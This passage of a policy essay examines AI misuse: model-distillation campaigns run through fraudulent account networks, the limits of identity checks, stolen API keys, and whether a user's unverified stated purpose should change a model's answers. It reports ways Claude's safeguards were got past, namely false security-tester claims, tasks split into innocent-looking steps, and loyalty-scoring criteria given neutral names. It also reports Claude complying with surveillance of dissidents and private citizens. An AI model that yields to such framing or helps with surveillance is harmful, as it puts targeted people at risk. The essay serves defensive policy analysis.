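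People affiliated with Alibaba ran the largest campaign, collecting over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. They used two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, they quickly moved their traffic to the second. The table shows how much each company would have used each account if it had spread its traffic evenly.

| Company and period | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
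|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu, ten days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

A limit of 500 exchanges per account per day would have affected only Alibaba. Moonshot's figure covers only the requests it passed on from its customers, but even its total of 23 million exchanges from May to July would come to only about 46 per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily send. Anthropic therefore looks for signs that accounts belong to the same network, and tries to attribute the network to an organisation before acting against it.

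Moonshot's customers thought they were using its own model, Kimi, but the company was secretly sending their requests to Claude and showing them Claude's answers. One customer, who Anthropic believes was linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance records of a single person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. Anthropic would have learned nothing about this user by checking the account holder's passport.

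These campaigns are strong evidence against relying on a name and a payment card. The evidence against requiring proof of identity is weaker, because Anthropic asks ordinary users for it only after signs of abuse, such as resale or access from a country the company doesn't serve. Determined criminals can also get around stricter checks. One Russian-speaking group collected verified accounts at other online services, sometimes by taking over sessions in which victims had just proved who they were.

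Identity checks work partly by making each account more expensive. If a false account costs $1 without a check and $100 with one, the price of 5,000 accounts rises from $5,000 to $500,000. That would seriously hinder someone who needs that many accounts to copy a model, though a large company might still pay. The check hardly deters a thief who needs only one account, because he pays just $99 more.

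Someone who uses a stolen key can make an honest customer look guilty. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and the requests appeared to the provider to come from the victim. Closing the account in such a case would cut off the customer for somebody else's crime, so the provider should contact the owner before treating the activity as the owner's own.

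### Does giving a reason change the answer?

The study of student defenders by Campbell and colleagues is still the best measurement of how claiming authorisation affects refusals. On the same tasks, models were about 1.6 times as likely to refuse when told the work was authorised. Newer models may respond differently.

The 2025 spying case seems to show the opposite, because Anthropic considers the spies' claim to be security testers the key to getting Claude to take part. But nobody ran the same tasks without that claim, and Claude might have done some of them without any explanation, since the spies had split the work into steps that each looked legitimate. Both findings can be true if a bare claim of permission sounds like an excuse, while a consistent role makes each later request seem normal.

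Anthropic's other cases suggest that a request's wording matters more than it should. An operator in the Central African Republic wanted to score staff on political loyalty. When Claude objected, he gave the criteria neutral names and kept the scoring. In a Chinese case, Claude refused to write a report on people the police wanted to control, but after further prompting it named ten private citizens as targets.

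Other users stated their purpose openly. A local state security bureau in China told Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state and had it write daily briefings on dissidents abroad. In one of the Chinese police and security cases, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard stopped it. The model and the monitors needed to take the stated purpose seriously, and better lie detection would not have helped them do that.

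### Should a model ignore reasons it can't check?

The argument for ignoring users' stated purposes is that a thief can type whatever a hired tester types. If claiming to be a tester gets a user more help and has no downside, every thief who knows this will make the claim. The claim then can't lower the odds that the user is a thief, and it raises them if some honest people don't explain themselves. Suppose one in 1,000 people who ask is a thief, and 90% of thieves but only 30% of honest people say they are hired testers. The odds that someone who says so is a thief are about one in 333, three times as high as before.

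Checking the user's stated purpose can reverse this, as vetting does for applicants. A provider should therefore not give more dangerous help because of a purpose nobody has checked.

The model should still consider the stated reason, because it can help the model choose a useful answer. If the maintainer says that he is preparing a patch, the model can explain how to repair each flaw and which to fix first. A thief who tells the same story gets repair instructions, which are of little use to him. The model doesn't need to verify the reason here, because it improves the honest user's answer without giving anyone information the model would otherwise withhold.

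A stated harmful purpose is also more believable than a stated harmless one, because hardly anyone gains by falsely announcing a plan to rob a company, except someone joking or testing the safeguards. OpenAI's policy already treats the two differently by refusing even general information to a user who states a harmful purpose. This rule catches only users who are careless or open about their purpose, but the Chinese surveillance cases show that some of them are engaged in serious misuse.

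If a user is asked for a reason and lies to get help, he also bears more of the blame for what follows, and the lie may later become evidence. A Russian procurement manager claimed that some German-made instruments were for civilian biomedical work. His emails to suppliers hid who the final users were, while the briefings he wrote for his director with Claude's help described how to get around European trade controls. An investigator with both sets of documents could easily show that the deception was deliberate.

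Whether a declaration of purpose deters lying depends on what the user has to lose. A user benefits from lying when the gain exceeds *r* × *F*, where *r* is the chance of being caught and *F* is the resulting loss. If the chance is one in ten, a security firm that would lose $1 million of business has an expected loss of $100,000, while a foreign spy who would lose only a $200 account has an expected loss of $20. Declarations therefore work best with established organisations, though Cadence's customer would have seemed to be one until someone checked its address.

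Evidence also helps only if somebody keeps it and can use it. The platform that served the chikungunya researchers used a zero-retention service to hide its content. A victim whose records are already for sale gains little from proof that the thief lied, so holding the user responsible afterward is a poor substitute for withholding the most dangerous help.

The maintainer looking for a program's flaws should explain what he is doing, because he will get a better answer. The tester should explain too, but he shouldn't get a working exploit on his word alone. He needs approval, and preferably a client who can confirm the job.

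The thief gains nothing by telling the tester's story to a model that follows these rules. If he steals the tester's API key, he can get the exploit until someone notices unfamiliar targets or connections, and the tester may take the blame. If the thief is himself a tester, approved under his own name and working for a real firm, his credentials are valid, and the company he attacks may be the only one that knows it never hired him.
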